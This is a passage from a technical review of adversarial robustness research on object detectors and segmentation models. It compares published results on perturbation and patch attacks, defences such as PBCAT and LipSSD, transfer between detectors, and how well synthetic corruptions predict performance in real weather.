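*LipSSD* addresses the same problem through the architecture. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input, measured by ℓ2 length. These limits multiply across layers, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers can't enlarge a perturbation, whereas ten layers that can each double it can together enlarge it about a thousandfold. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD's backbone and class head almost entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers and left the box head unconstrained. The constraint rules out ordinary pre-trained weights, so they trained the detector without them.

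On VOC, $A_{cls}$ with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reduced an ordinary SSD's score from 78.7 to 1.8. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 image, that budget changes each colour value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. LipSSD, which was not trained on attacked images, scored only 56.6 on clean images but 16.6 under the same attack. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, a looser version of LipSSD matched the ordinary SSD on clean images (80.0 against 79.8) and scored 53.8 against 22.9 under $A_{cls}$. However, the ℓ2 budget on KITTI was only 1, which averages 0.14 steps per value over a 1024 × 1024 image.

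So a detector can gain some robustness without an adversarially pre-trained backbone. This doesn't really contradict Li and colleagues, since most of the constrained layers are in the backbone. Lébé and colleagues also describe one of their results as consistent with the backbone's importance.

Combining the two approaches may also help, but the evidence is mixed. With MTD training and an ℓ2 budget of 5, the looser constrained detector beat the standard SSD by up to 15 points under all four attacks that neither was trained on. It did worse than the standard SSD under $A_{cls}$. Its lowest score across the six attacks was 13.2, against 15.1 for the standard SSD, so an attacker who can choose among them would find the constrained detector slightly easier to defeat.

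In the same experiments, an SSD trained with MTD scored 7.5 under $A_{cls}$ with batch normalisation and 16.8 without it. Its clean score was 46.6 with batch normalisation and 64.1 without it, though the optimiser probably changed as well. Such details can affect scores about as much as a robust backbone, so comparing two defences requires holding them fixed.

The choice of training attacks may be another factor. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving boxes and changing classes, worked better than training on any single attack. MTD and CWAT vary the loss much less than such a mix does, which may be why they gained nothing over plain training.

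### Where the head does matter

The strongest evidence against a general rule about heads comes from *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two of the same researchers. *PBCAT* tests the three detectors that use the robust ResNet-50 recipe against perturbations that cover only part of the image but can change the pixels there by a large amount. "COCO patches" are small squares computed for each object. The other three attacks are designed to hide people, one with a printable patch (AdvPatch) and two with patterned clothing (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). The scores are AP50.

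| Detector with robust backbone | COCO patches | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The detectors are again fairly close under the patches on COCO, but they differ enormously under the attacks on people. DN-DETR, which did best under $A_{cls}$, misses almost everyone in patterned clothing. All three detectors have the same type of backbone and adversarial training. The finding that heads hardly matter therefore seems to hold for small perturbations of the whole image, which the detectors were trained on, but it can fail badly for other attacks.

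Even so, Li, Zhu and colleagues consider an adversarially pre-trained backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors. They left the YOLO series out of their study because YOLO models use custom backbones, for which no adversarially pre-trained weights were available.

### Detection transformers under better attacks

Detectors related to DN-DETR once appeared somewhat robust without any special training. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran ten steps of PGD on DETR with ResNet-50, within a limit of 10/255. Its mAP on COCO fell from 42.0 to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on the setting. Going by their formula, the step sizes were 0.03 and 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 0.75 and 2.5 times the limit. Li and colleagues had found in their retest that steps this large relative to the limit were too coarse.

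Newer attacks designed for these models reduce accuracy much further. AFOG, the attack in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, learns which regions of an image are most vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there. The August 2026 attack in *Corrupting Attention* disrupts the attention scores in the encoder without using the detector's output. The encoder refines the backbone's features before the object queries use them. Both attacks use ten steps at 8/255 (about 0.031). DINO is again the detector based on DETR. EVA is a vision transformer, and the whole detector that uses it has over a billion parameters.

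| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | AFOG | Encoder-attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 |

Random noise of the same size lowers DETR only to 39.9. Every perturbation within 8/255 is also within 10/255. If the two groups used the same published DETR weights, as the clean scores suggest, DETR's worst-case score in the earlier test was therefore below 1, and it kept 7 to 9.5 points because the attack was weak.

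The mAP scores that remain in the table may also overstate robustness. For DINO with Swin-L, pushing the attention scores towards a different target lowered mAP from 4.7 to 1.4. EVA's 11.6 may reflect some robustness, or ten steps towards this target may just be a weak attack on that model.

It's less clear that these results require an attack on attention. Li and colleagues had already reduced an ordinarily trained DN-DETR from 41.4 to 0.1 mAP with $A_{cls}$, at half the budget and with 20 steps. DN-DETR is a different model, but it is closely related to both DETR and DINO. *Corrupting Attention* compares its attack with published results for other methods, but not with a well-tuned PGD attack on the class loss. Its perturbations also pass through the backbone before they reach the encoder, so they may work largely by corrupting the backbone's features. Applying the same kind of loss directly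 to those features would help to show whether the damage comes from corrupting them or from corrupting attention.

The newer attacks also add to the doubt about DetecBench's ReM scores for query-based detectors, because those scores come from generic attacks at the same budget. The robust DN-DETR would be a more interesting target, but *Corrupting Attention* covers only ordinarily trained detectors. Running its attack on DN-DETR with the robust backbone would show how much of the 27.7 AP50 reflects real robustness.

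## Transferred attacks and adversarial patches tested on many detectors

Most of the attacks described so far used the weights of the detector they attacked, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Researchers imitate this situation with transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one detector (the surrogate) and apply it to another (the target). Someone trying to fool a street camera also can't edit its images pixel by pixel, so researchers test adversarial patches, which change only part of a scene but can change it a lot. Detectors differ far more on these tests than under white-box attacks on the whole image, where nearly all of them fail. The differences are harder to interpret, though, because they often depend on the surrogate the attacker used.

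### What a transferred attack measures

A white-box score estimates how much damage an attack can do within the perturbation budget, while a transfer score also depends on how similar the surrogate and target models are. A detector may keep its score under a transferred attack because it is robust, or only because its features differ from the surrogate's. In the second case, using another surrogate could reverse the ranking of detectors.

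Like any attack score, a transfer score is only an upper bound on the model's worst-case score, and usually a loose one. Transfer also provides a simple check on white-box tests. If a perturbation computed on another model does more damage than one computed on the target, the white-box attack was too weak.

### Seven detectors as surrogates and targets

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, used each of seven detectors as both surrogate and target, for a total of 49 pairs. They ran the EBAD attack on 500 COCO images, with a budget of 10/255 and at most ten queries. The table shows the percentage of AP50 that each target lost. The last column comes from a separate test of random noise, with the same maximum size, on all 5,000 validation images.

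| Target | Attack on its own weights | Mean over six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that white-box and black-box robustness are unrelated. Their main example is the small YOLOv3 with MobileNet, which lost the most under the white-box attack and the least under transferred attacks. They also describe DETR and GLIP as relatively robust.

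The attacks in the white-box column are too weak to support either conclusion. TOG, another attack in the same paper, cut Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 58.1 to 25.8 using ten steps on the target's own weights, while EBAD left it at 45.1. DETR also fails the check above, because it lost 8.8% to perturbations from RetinaNet and only 8.0% to those from its own weights. Its small loss here is a failure of the attack, since the attack on its encoder attention had left it with less than 1 mAP at a slightly smaller budget.

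The transferred attacks were weak too. Random noise reduced every target's performance by more than half as much as the average transferred perturbation did. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet lost the most under both noise and transferred attacks, while the two YOLOv3 models lost little under either, so part of the ranking may just reflect sensitivity to noise.

### Attacks computed on several surrogates

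An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several detectors at once, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will fool others. Nguyen and colleagues made three such sets of perturbed COCO images and tested them on older and newer detectors (26 according to the text, though the results list 23). While generating each set, they used RetinaNet with ResNet-50 as the target. These are some of the losses in AP50, in percent:

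| Target | Random noise | Faster R-CNN + YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN + YOLOv3 + FCOS + SSD | YOLOv3 + GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| Libra R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
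| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The largest versions of the two vision-language detectors, GLIP with Swin-L and Grounding DINO with Swin-B, were the most robust. Nguyen and colleagues see a general trend of newer detectors losing less, but the old and small YOLOv3 with MobileNet lost less than any version of RTMDet with all three sets of surrogates. They also report that RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO always lost less than 10%, which is true only for the first pair of surrogates. With four surrogates, the smallest RTMDet lost 12.3% and one version of GLIP lost 13.6%.

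Some of the vision-language detectors' advantage comes from the choice of surrogates. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the surrogate pair raised the smaller Grounding DINO's loss from 5.8% to 8.0% and lowered that of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 from 15.1% to 12.2%. Grounding DINO still lost less than the ResNet detectors, so similarity to the surrogate doesn't fully explain the difference. The larger versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO did better than the smaller ones under every attack and under noise.

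Attacks computed on four surrogate models instead of two did more damage to every target model that wasn't itself a surrogate. The paper attributes this to the surrogates' diversity, but the test changed both their number and their diversity.

mAP again fell most on small objects. With four surrogates, Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 14.2% of its mAP on small objects and 3.5% on large ones, while Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 33.0% and 20.9%. The paper notes that the gap is narrower for newer detectors. That is true in percentage points, but Grounding DINO's loss was four times as large on small objects as on large ones, compared with 1.6 times for Faster R-CNN.

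### Does a shared backbone help the attacker?

In one of the first transfer tests, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacked Faster R-CNN, SSD300 and SSD512, all with VGG16, an older convolutional backbone. On PASCAL VOC, perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN hardly affected the SSD models, lowering SSD300's mAP from 76.1 to 75.8 and SSD512's from 79.8 to 78.1. Perturbations computed on SSD512 lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.4 to 36.0.

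Image size can explain part of this. The Faster R-CNN perturbations were made for images of 600 × 600 pixels, and shrinking the images blurs the perturbations' fine detail. When Chow and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 300 × 300 and tested Faster R-CNN on them again, its score recovered from 2.6 to 50.2. But at 500 × 500 the score was only 15.1, so resizing probably doesn't explain why the attack failed on SSD512.

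Later studies found that a shared backbone does help attacks transfer. Li and colleagues attacked each of their adversarially trained detectors on COCO with perturbations made on the others, at 4/255. DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 49.1 AP50 without an attack and 27.7 under an attack on its own weights. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN and FCOS with the same backbone reduced its score to 33.9 and 34.0, and those from three detectors with ConvNeXt-T reduced it to between 35.3 and 35.9. Sharing a backbone made a larger difference for Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, which scored 36.3 under perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone and 41.0 to 42.6 under those from the ResNet-50 detectors.

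Even a perturbation from a detector with a different head and backbone lowered DN-DETR's score by more than 13 points, and sharing the backbone added less than two points to that drop. Attacks generally transfer well between these adversarially trained detectors, and somewhat better when the detectors share a backbone.

The effect is far larger in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, an August 2026 study by three Qualcomm researchers. They attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, and tested every perturbation on all eleven. They ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual, on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K. The table shows the mAP of five targets under perturbations from four of the models.

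| Target | Clean | From Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | From Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | From Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

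A perturbation computed on RetinaNet did nearly as much damage to a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone as one computed on that Faster R-CNN. A perturbation computed on a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone left the same target with a score of 18.4. Perturbations also transferred between tasks, as one computed on the Faster R-CNN detector reduced Mask R-CNN's segmentation score from 19.8 to 1.5. A single perturbation could therefore disrupt both detection and segmentation in a car that runs them on similar backbones.

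The two Swin models don't follow this pattern. Faster R-CNN with Swin-T was attacked with perturbations made on ten other models, and those made on Mask2Former with Swin-T did the least damage. Mask2Former also kept more of its score than any other model under an attack on its own weights, so the attack may not have found strong perturbations on it. The evidence for the shared-backbone effect therefore comes mainly from ResNets.

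Nguyen and colleagues point out that a shared backbone doesn't guarantee a large drop. In their results, though, three of the four detectors with ResNet-50 lost more on average when the surrogate also used ResNet-50. RetinaNet, for example, lost 13.6% on average under attacks made with those surrogates and 8.6% under attacks made with the others. For DETR there was no difference.

Detectors that share a backbone can share pre-trained weights as well as a design. Li and colleagues give detectors with the same backbone the same pre-trained weights and then train the backbone slowly, so the detectors' features probably stay similar. The ResNet-50 models in the Qualcomm study may well have a common starting point too. None of these studies compared two ResNet-50 detectors pre-trained separately, which would show whether attacks transfer because of the shared design or the shared weights.

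### Patches and noise

Most tests use patches meant to hide an object, usually a person, although some make a detector detect objects that aren't there. A single patch generally has to work on many images. Related attacks spread the pattern over a whole outfit or the body of a car. Patch size, position, viewing angle and lighting all affect the result, so scores from two papers are comparable only if these match.

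Patches can transfer even from classifiers to detectors, though the effect is small. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) put ten published patches made for three old image classifiers on COCO images, then added noise to the same images.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 |
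| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

All five detectors lost 8% or 9% of their clean score to the patches, and some of that loss may be because a patch covers part of the scene. When noise was combined with the patches, they lost between a third and more than half. Kumar and Agarwal read this as evidence that patches and noise together form a stronger attack that transfers to detectors. However, they report no detector results for noise alone, and noise is among the corruptions that hurt detectors most, so the patches may have added little to the effect of the noise.

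### PADetBench: 48 detectors in simulated streets

Printed attacks are hard to compare outdoors because the sunlight changes and nobody can photograph two patterns from exactly the same spot. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by testing in CARLA, a driving simulator. It places the finished patterns from 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs onto 3D models.

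For each attack, the program renders three objects at three places, in ten kinds of weather, from eight directions, two camera heights and five distances, which makes 7,200 images. It then renders the same scenes with the clean object and with a random pattern. Sun position, shadows and camera stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the pattern.

The main measure is the percentage of recall a detector loses relative to the clean scenes. Vehicle attacks reduced average recall by up to 50%, and the strongest, ACTIVE, reduced recall by more than 70% on some detectors. Attacks on people reduced average recall by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues think attacks on people are weaker because many are flat patches, which work only from certain directions, while the stronger vehicle attacks account for the object's 3D shape.

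The newer YOLO models, RTMDet and a one-stage detector with an EfficientNet backbone were the most robust. DDQ was the most robust of the eight transformer-based models. A high score on clean images didn't guarantee robustness.

This is largely a transfer test, because the patterns were designed to attack other, often older detectors, and a few were made for aerial images or depth estimation. Lian and colleagues say that the attacks lag behind the newest detectors. YOLO and RTMDet may therefore have done well because they are robust, or only because the patterns weren't designed to attack them.

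The choice of recall may also favour some detector families. If an attack lowers a detector's confidence in a car from 0.9 to 0.03, recall still counts the car as found as long as the detector outputs the box. The default settings of MMDetection, the software library behind the benchmark, discard Faster R-CNN's boxes below a confidence of 0.05 but keep RTMDet's down to 0.001. If Lian and colleagues kept these defaults, the car would count as found for RTMDet but not for Faster R-CNN, although a real system would probably ignore both boxes. Lian and colleagues also report mAP, which penalises low-confidence detections more, but base their main conclusions on recall.

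### Eleven defences against patches

Many defences try to find a patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the same images. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then put each patch on test images from COCO and INRIA-Person, a set of photographs of pedestrians, which gave 94,000 images. They made each patch for a particular detector with access to its weights, so this is a white-box test of the detectors.

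Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning they offer no guarantee. The table gives their person AP50 against attacks that hide people. The mean covers all 11 detectors, and the lowest score is for the worst combination of patch and detector. The last column summarises what happened when Zheng and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 | Against adapted attacks |
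|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Segments the patch | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Detects the patch | 75.9 | 46.9 | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Smooths areas of strong pixel variation | 71.6 | 29.6 | Vulnerable |
| AD-YOLO | Detects the patch | 63.1 | 26.6 | Vulnerable |
| SAC | Segments the patch | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
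| Jedi | Looks for areas of high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | Fairly robust |
| Zmask | Looks for overactive features | 56.7 | 6.4 | Fairly robust |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | Fairly robust |

Adapted attacks largely defeat many of the defences, including some of the best in the ordinary test. PAD did well in both tests but takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. It also did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

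PAD and DIFFender also need to be tested against stronger attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the defenses' robustness to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through PAD's large segmentation model and DIFFender's random diffusion process. These are typical conditions for gradient masking, and an attack that gets around them might be much more effective.

The benchmark also shows that a defence's accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A defence can also lower a detector's score under attack, as NutNet did for YOLOv7, from 65.1 to 63.7.

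Natural-looking patches, such as those resembling a dog, evaded many defences. Against one such attack, SAC left the score unchanged at 73.5. But these patches were also much weaker. Undefended detectors kept 71 to 73 AP50 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three patches that were more conspicuous. Retraining three defences on the new dataset raised their scores by 15 points on average. Against a clothing pattern missing from the training data, retraining raised SAC's score from 4.2 to 71.3, but AD-YOLO's only from 18.3 to 22.4.

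The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they can prove that no patch within stated limits on size and number changes certain detections. With one patch per image, they scored between 68 and 72 on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, compared with 86 to 87 for NutNet. These scores come from an ordinary attack, so they don't measure the guarantee, which is the main reason to use these two defences.

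### PBCAT: training on patches

Adversarial training does not require finding the patch. PBCAT, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, starts from a robust backbone and trains on two perturbations at once. One changes the whole image by up to 4/255, and the other changes small squares inside about half of the objects by up to 64/255. PBCAT places the squares where the loss is most sensitive to change.

The table shows person AP50 for Faster R-CNN against the patch and the two clothing patterns from the last section, with every attack adapted to the defence. The ordinary detector scores 96.2 on the clean INRIA images used for AdvPatch and 86.4 on the clean synthetic scenes used for the clothing.

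| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| AD-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MTD | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Adversarial training, robust backbone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6 AP50 against either clothing pattern. They include Jedi, which had held up fairly well against adapted patches in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Defences that try to locate a patch work poorly when the pattern covers the whole outfit. Even adversarial training on small perturbations of the whole image did far better than these ten. PBCAT did best by a wide margin and still scored 95.4 on clean INRIA images.

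Both perturbations are necessary. Training on plain square patches alone gave 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence, and less than 2 against the clothing. Adding the small perturbation of the whole image raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, and choosing the most sensitive squares did the rest. (The paper gives PBCAT's AdvTexture score as 60.2 in some tables and 63.3 in others.)

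The gains vary between detectors:

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

DN-DETR gained more than 50 points against AdvPatch and AdvCaT but is still easy to fool with AdvTexture, while FCOS has more trouble with AdvCaT. The detection head therefore still affects robustness to these attacks, even after training on patches. Adversarial training can also reduce robustness. The ordinary version of FCOS scored 53.9 against AdvPatch, while the version with a robust backbone but no patch training scored only 29.9.

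These scores are again upper bounds, because each column shows the result of a single attack with its original settings. Li, Zhu and colleagues did attack PBCAT directly through its gradients, which is the right test for adversarial training. On COCO, where small patches can appear on every object, PBCAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training was much smaller, at 1.1 points for FCOS and 0.7 for DN-DETR.

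### Do the rankings agree?

A few types of detector appear in enough tests to compare. The first column below shows how much AP50 fell in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of perturbations transferred from four surrogate models. The second shows the AP50 for people that remained when Zheng and colleagues applied patches made for each detector. The last column shows the score that remained after a white-box perturbation of the whole image, taken from four studies with different datasets and budgets.

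| Detector | Loss to transferred perturbations | AP50 left by its own patches | Score left by a white-box perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 46.4 | 0.1 |
| RetinaNet | 23% | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 9% | 28.4 | 3.5 |
| DETR or Deformable DETR | 25% | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The backbones also differ between columns, so only large differences mean much. The white-box perturbations bring every detector's score close to zero, so they are almost no help in ranking the detectors. In the other two columns, YOLOv3 lost much less than Faster R-CNN to transferred perturbations, but Faster R-CNN kept far more of its score under patches made for it.

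DETR and its relatives had the most consistent results, doing badly in both. Deformable DETR had the lowest undefended score of the 11 detectors in the patch benchmark, and the ordinary DN-DETR fell to 2.4 against AdvPatch. DDQ, another relative of DETR, is a partial exception because it did well in *PADetBench*, although the patterns used there were made for other models.

RTMDet ranks high in both tests with transferred attacks. In DetecBench's white-box test, a detector that was probably RTMDet ranged from one of the better detectors to one of the worst, depending on its backbone. RTMDet's good transfer results are therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who has its weights.

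The claim that newer YOLO models are more robust has better support. They did well in *PADetBench* and against patches that Zheng and colleagues made specifically for them. With no defense, average AP50 for detecting people under attack rose with each version tested, from 21.7 for YOLOv2 through 28.4, 40.0 and 46.0 to 65.1 for YOLOv7. These averages include the weak natural-looking patches, and the attack methods may suit older versions better, so the true improvement could be smaller.

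## Whether synthetic corruptions predict failures in real conditions

Corruption benchmarks mostly use synthetic images, because a program can degrade any labelled dataset, while real bad weather has to be photographed and labelled by hand. The Mannheim group tested whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones. Segmentation models that do better on synthetic corruptions overall also tend to do better in real bad weather, but the link is weak for fog and night, and it doesn't show how much performance a model will lose. The group's conclusion that synthetic images can stand in for real ones is therefore stronger than its data support.

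### Comparing Cityscapes corruptions with real weather

The real images come from ACDC, a dataset of 4,006 street images that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded in Switzerland with a GoPro camera. The images are split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers also drove each route in clear weather, and annotators used the clear images to label areas they could not identify in the bad-weather image alone, such as road under snow. Labelling one image took 3.3 hours on average. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can be tested on it without changes.

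In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, the Mannheim group compared the mIoU of Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC with their mIoU on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3. The paper lists 26 backbone-head combinations for this test, some at two image sizes. It measures agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

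| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges in the last column come from the standard formula for 26 independent models, not from the paper. They are probably too narrow, since six sizes of SegFormer are hardly independent. Even so, the ranges for fog and brightness include zero, so the data don't establish a link for either. GAM, the lowest score across the corruptions, correlated slightly better with ACDC than the mean score did.

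The group's two papers describe these results differently. The appendix of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* cites even the weak correlations as further support for using synthetic corruptions instead of collecting real images. The companion paper is more careful and says that synthetic fog and brightness fail to capture the real conditions.

The result for night is poor because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so the comparison is between overexposed daytime images and dark ones. None of the 15 corruptions simulates darkness or rain, although night and rain images make up half of ACDC.

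### A good predictor need not resemble the real condition

Synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The group suggests that frost and fog may look moderately similar to a model. Another explanation is that the correlations mostly reflect how good the models are in general.

If synthetic and real scores each correlated at 0.85 with clean scores and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, close to the 0.76 that the group found. Synthetic corruptions are only worth the effort if they predict real performance better than clean scores do, but neither paper reports how well clean Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores.

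The 2024 BRAVO challenge offers a second test. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) scored nearly 100 submissions on ACDC and on several synthetic versions of Cityscapes. One version adds raindrops to the lens, another adds light flares, and a third replaces the road and pavement with random backgrounds. The scores combine accuracy with measures of how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. The table shows how the submissions' scores on the synthetic images correlated with their scores in each real condition.

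| Synthetic change | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Light flares | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random backgrounds | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Models' performance on synthetic raindrops predicted their performance in real rain less well than their performance on flares or random backgrounds did, although neither of those looks like rain. This fits the explanation that the correlations mostly reflect the models' general quality. It also means a high correlation, such as the 0.87 for snow, is weak evidence that a corruption is realistic.

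Night is again the hardest condition to predict. Scores in real fog, rain and snow correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.97, but with night scores at only 0.72 to 0.80, so even performance in real bad weather by day only partly predicts performance at night.

### Correlation says little about the size of the drop

Even if synthetic and real scores correlated perfectly, a synthetic test could overestimate every model's real score by 30 points. Someone deciding whether a car can drive safely in snow needs to know the real score.

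Snow has the highest correlation in the Mannheim study, but synthetic snow seems to be much harsher than real snow. In Kamann and Rother's tests, DeepLabv3+ averaged between 12 and 19 mIoU under synthetic snow with the three backbones shown earlier. Sakaridis and colleagues measured 42.0 for a DeepLabv3+ in real snow. For fog, the synthetic scores were higher, at 47 to 64 compared with 45.7 in real fog. The two studies used different weights, and the synthetic scores are averages over five severities, so only the large gap for snow is clear.

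The real scores also reflect differences other than weather. ACDC was recorded in a different country and with a different camera from Cityscapes, and its camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. With labels for the clear-weather images of the same routes, researchers could measure how much of the drop remains when only the weather changes.

A synthetic test can also become less informative once developers train on similar images. SFSU, a model trained on synthetic fog (Foggy Cityscapes), scored 45.6 on ACDC's real fog images, while RefineNet, an older segmentation network trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, scored 46.4. SFSU would presumably have done well on a synthetic fog test, even though it was no better than RefineNet in real fog. CMAda, whose training included both real and synthetic fog images, scored 51.2.

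### All the models learned from the same images

Every model in the Mannheim comparison was trained on Cityscapes, and none was trained to resist corruptions. The result may not hold for models with more varied training data. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that earlier studies of robustness and reliability in segmentation left out semi-supervised models, which learn from both labelled and unlabelled images.

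Results from Sakaridis and colleagues show how much the training data can change a ranking. All scores are mIoU on ACDC. The first five score columns are for models trained on Cityscapes, and the last is for the same architectures trained on ACDC.

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All | All, trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 65.3 |
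| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 75.0 |

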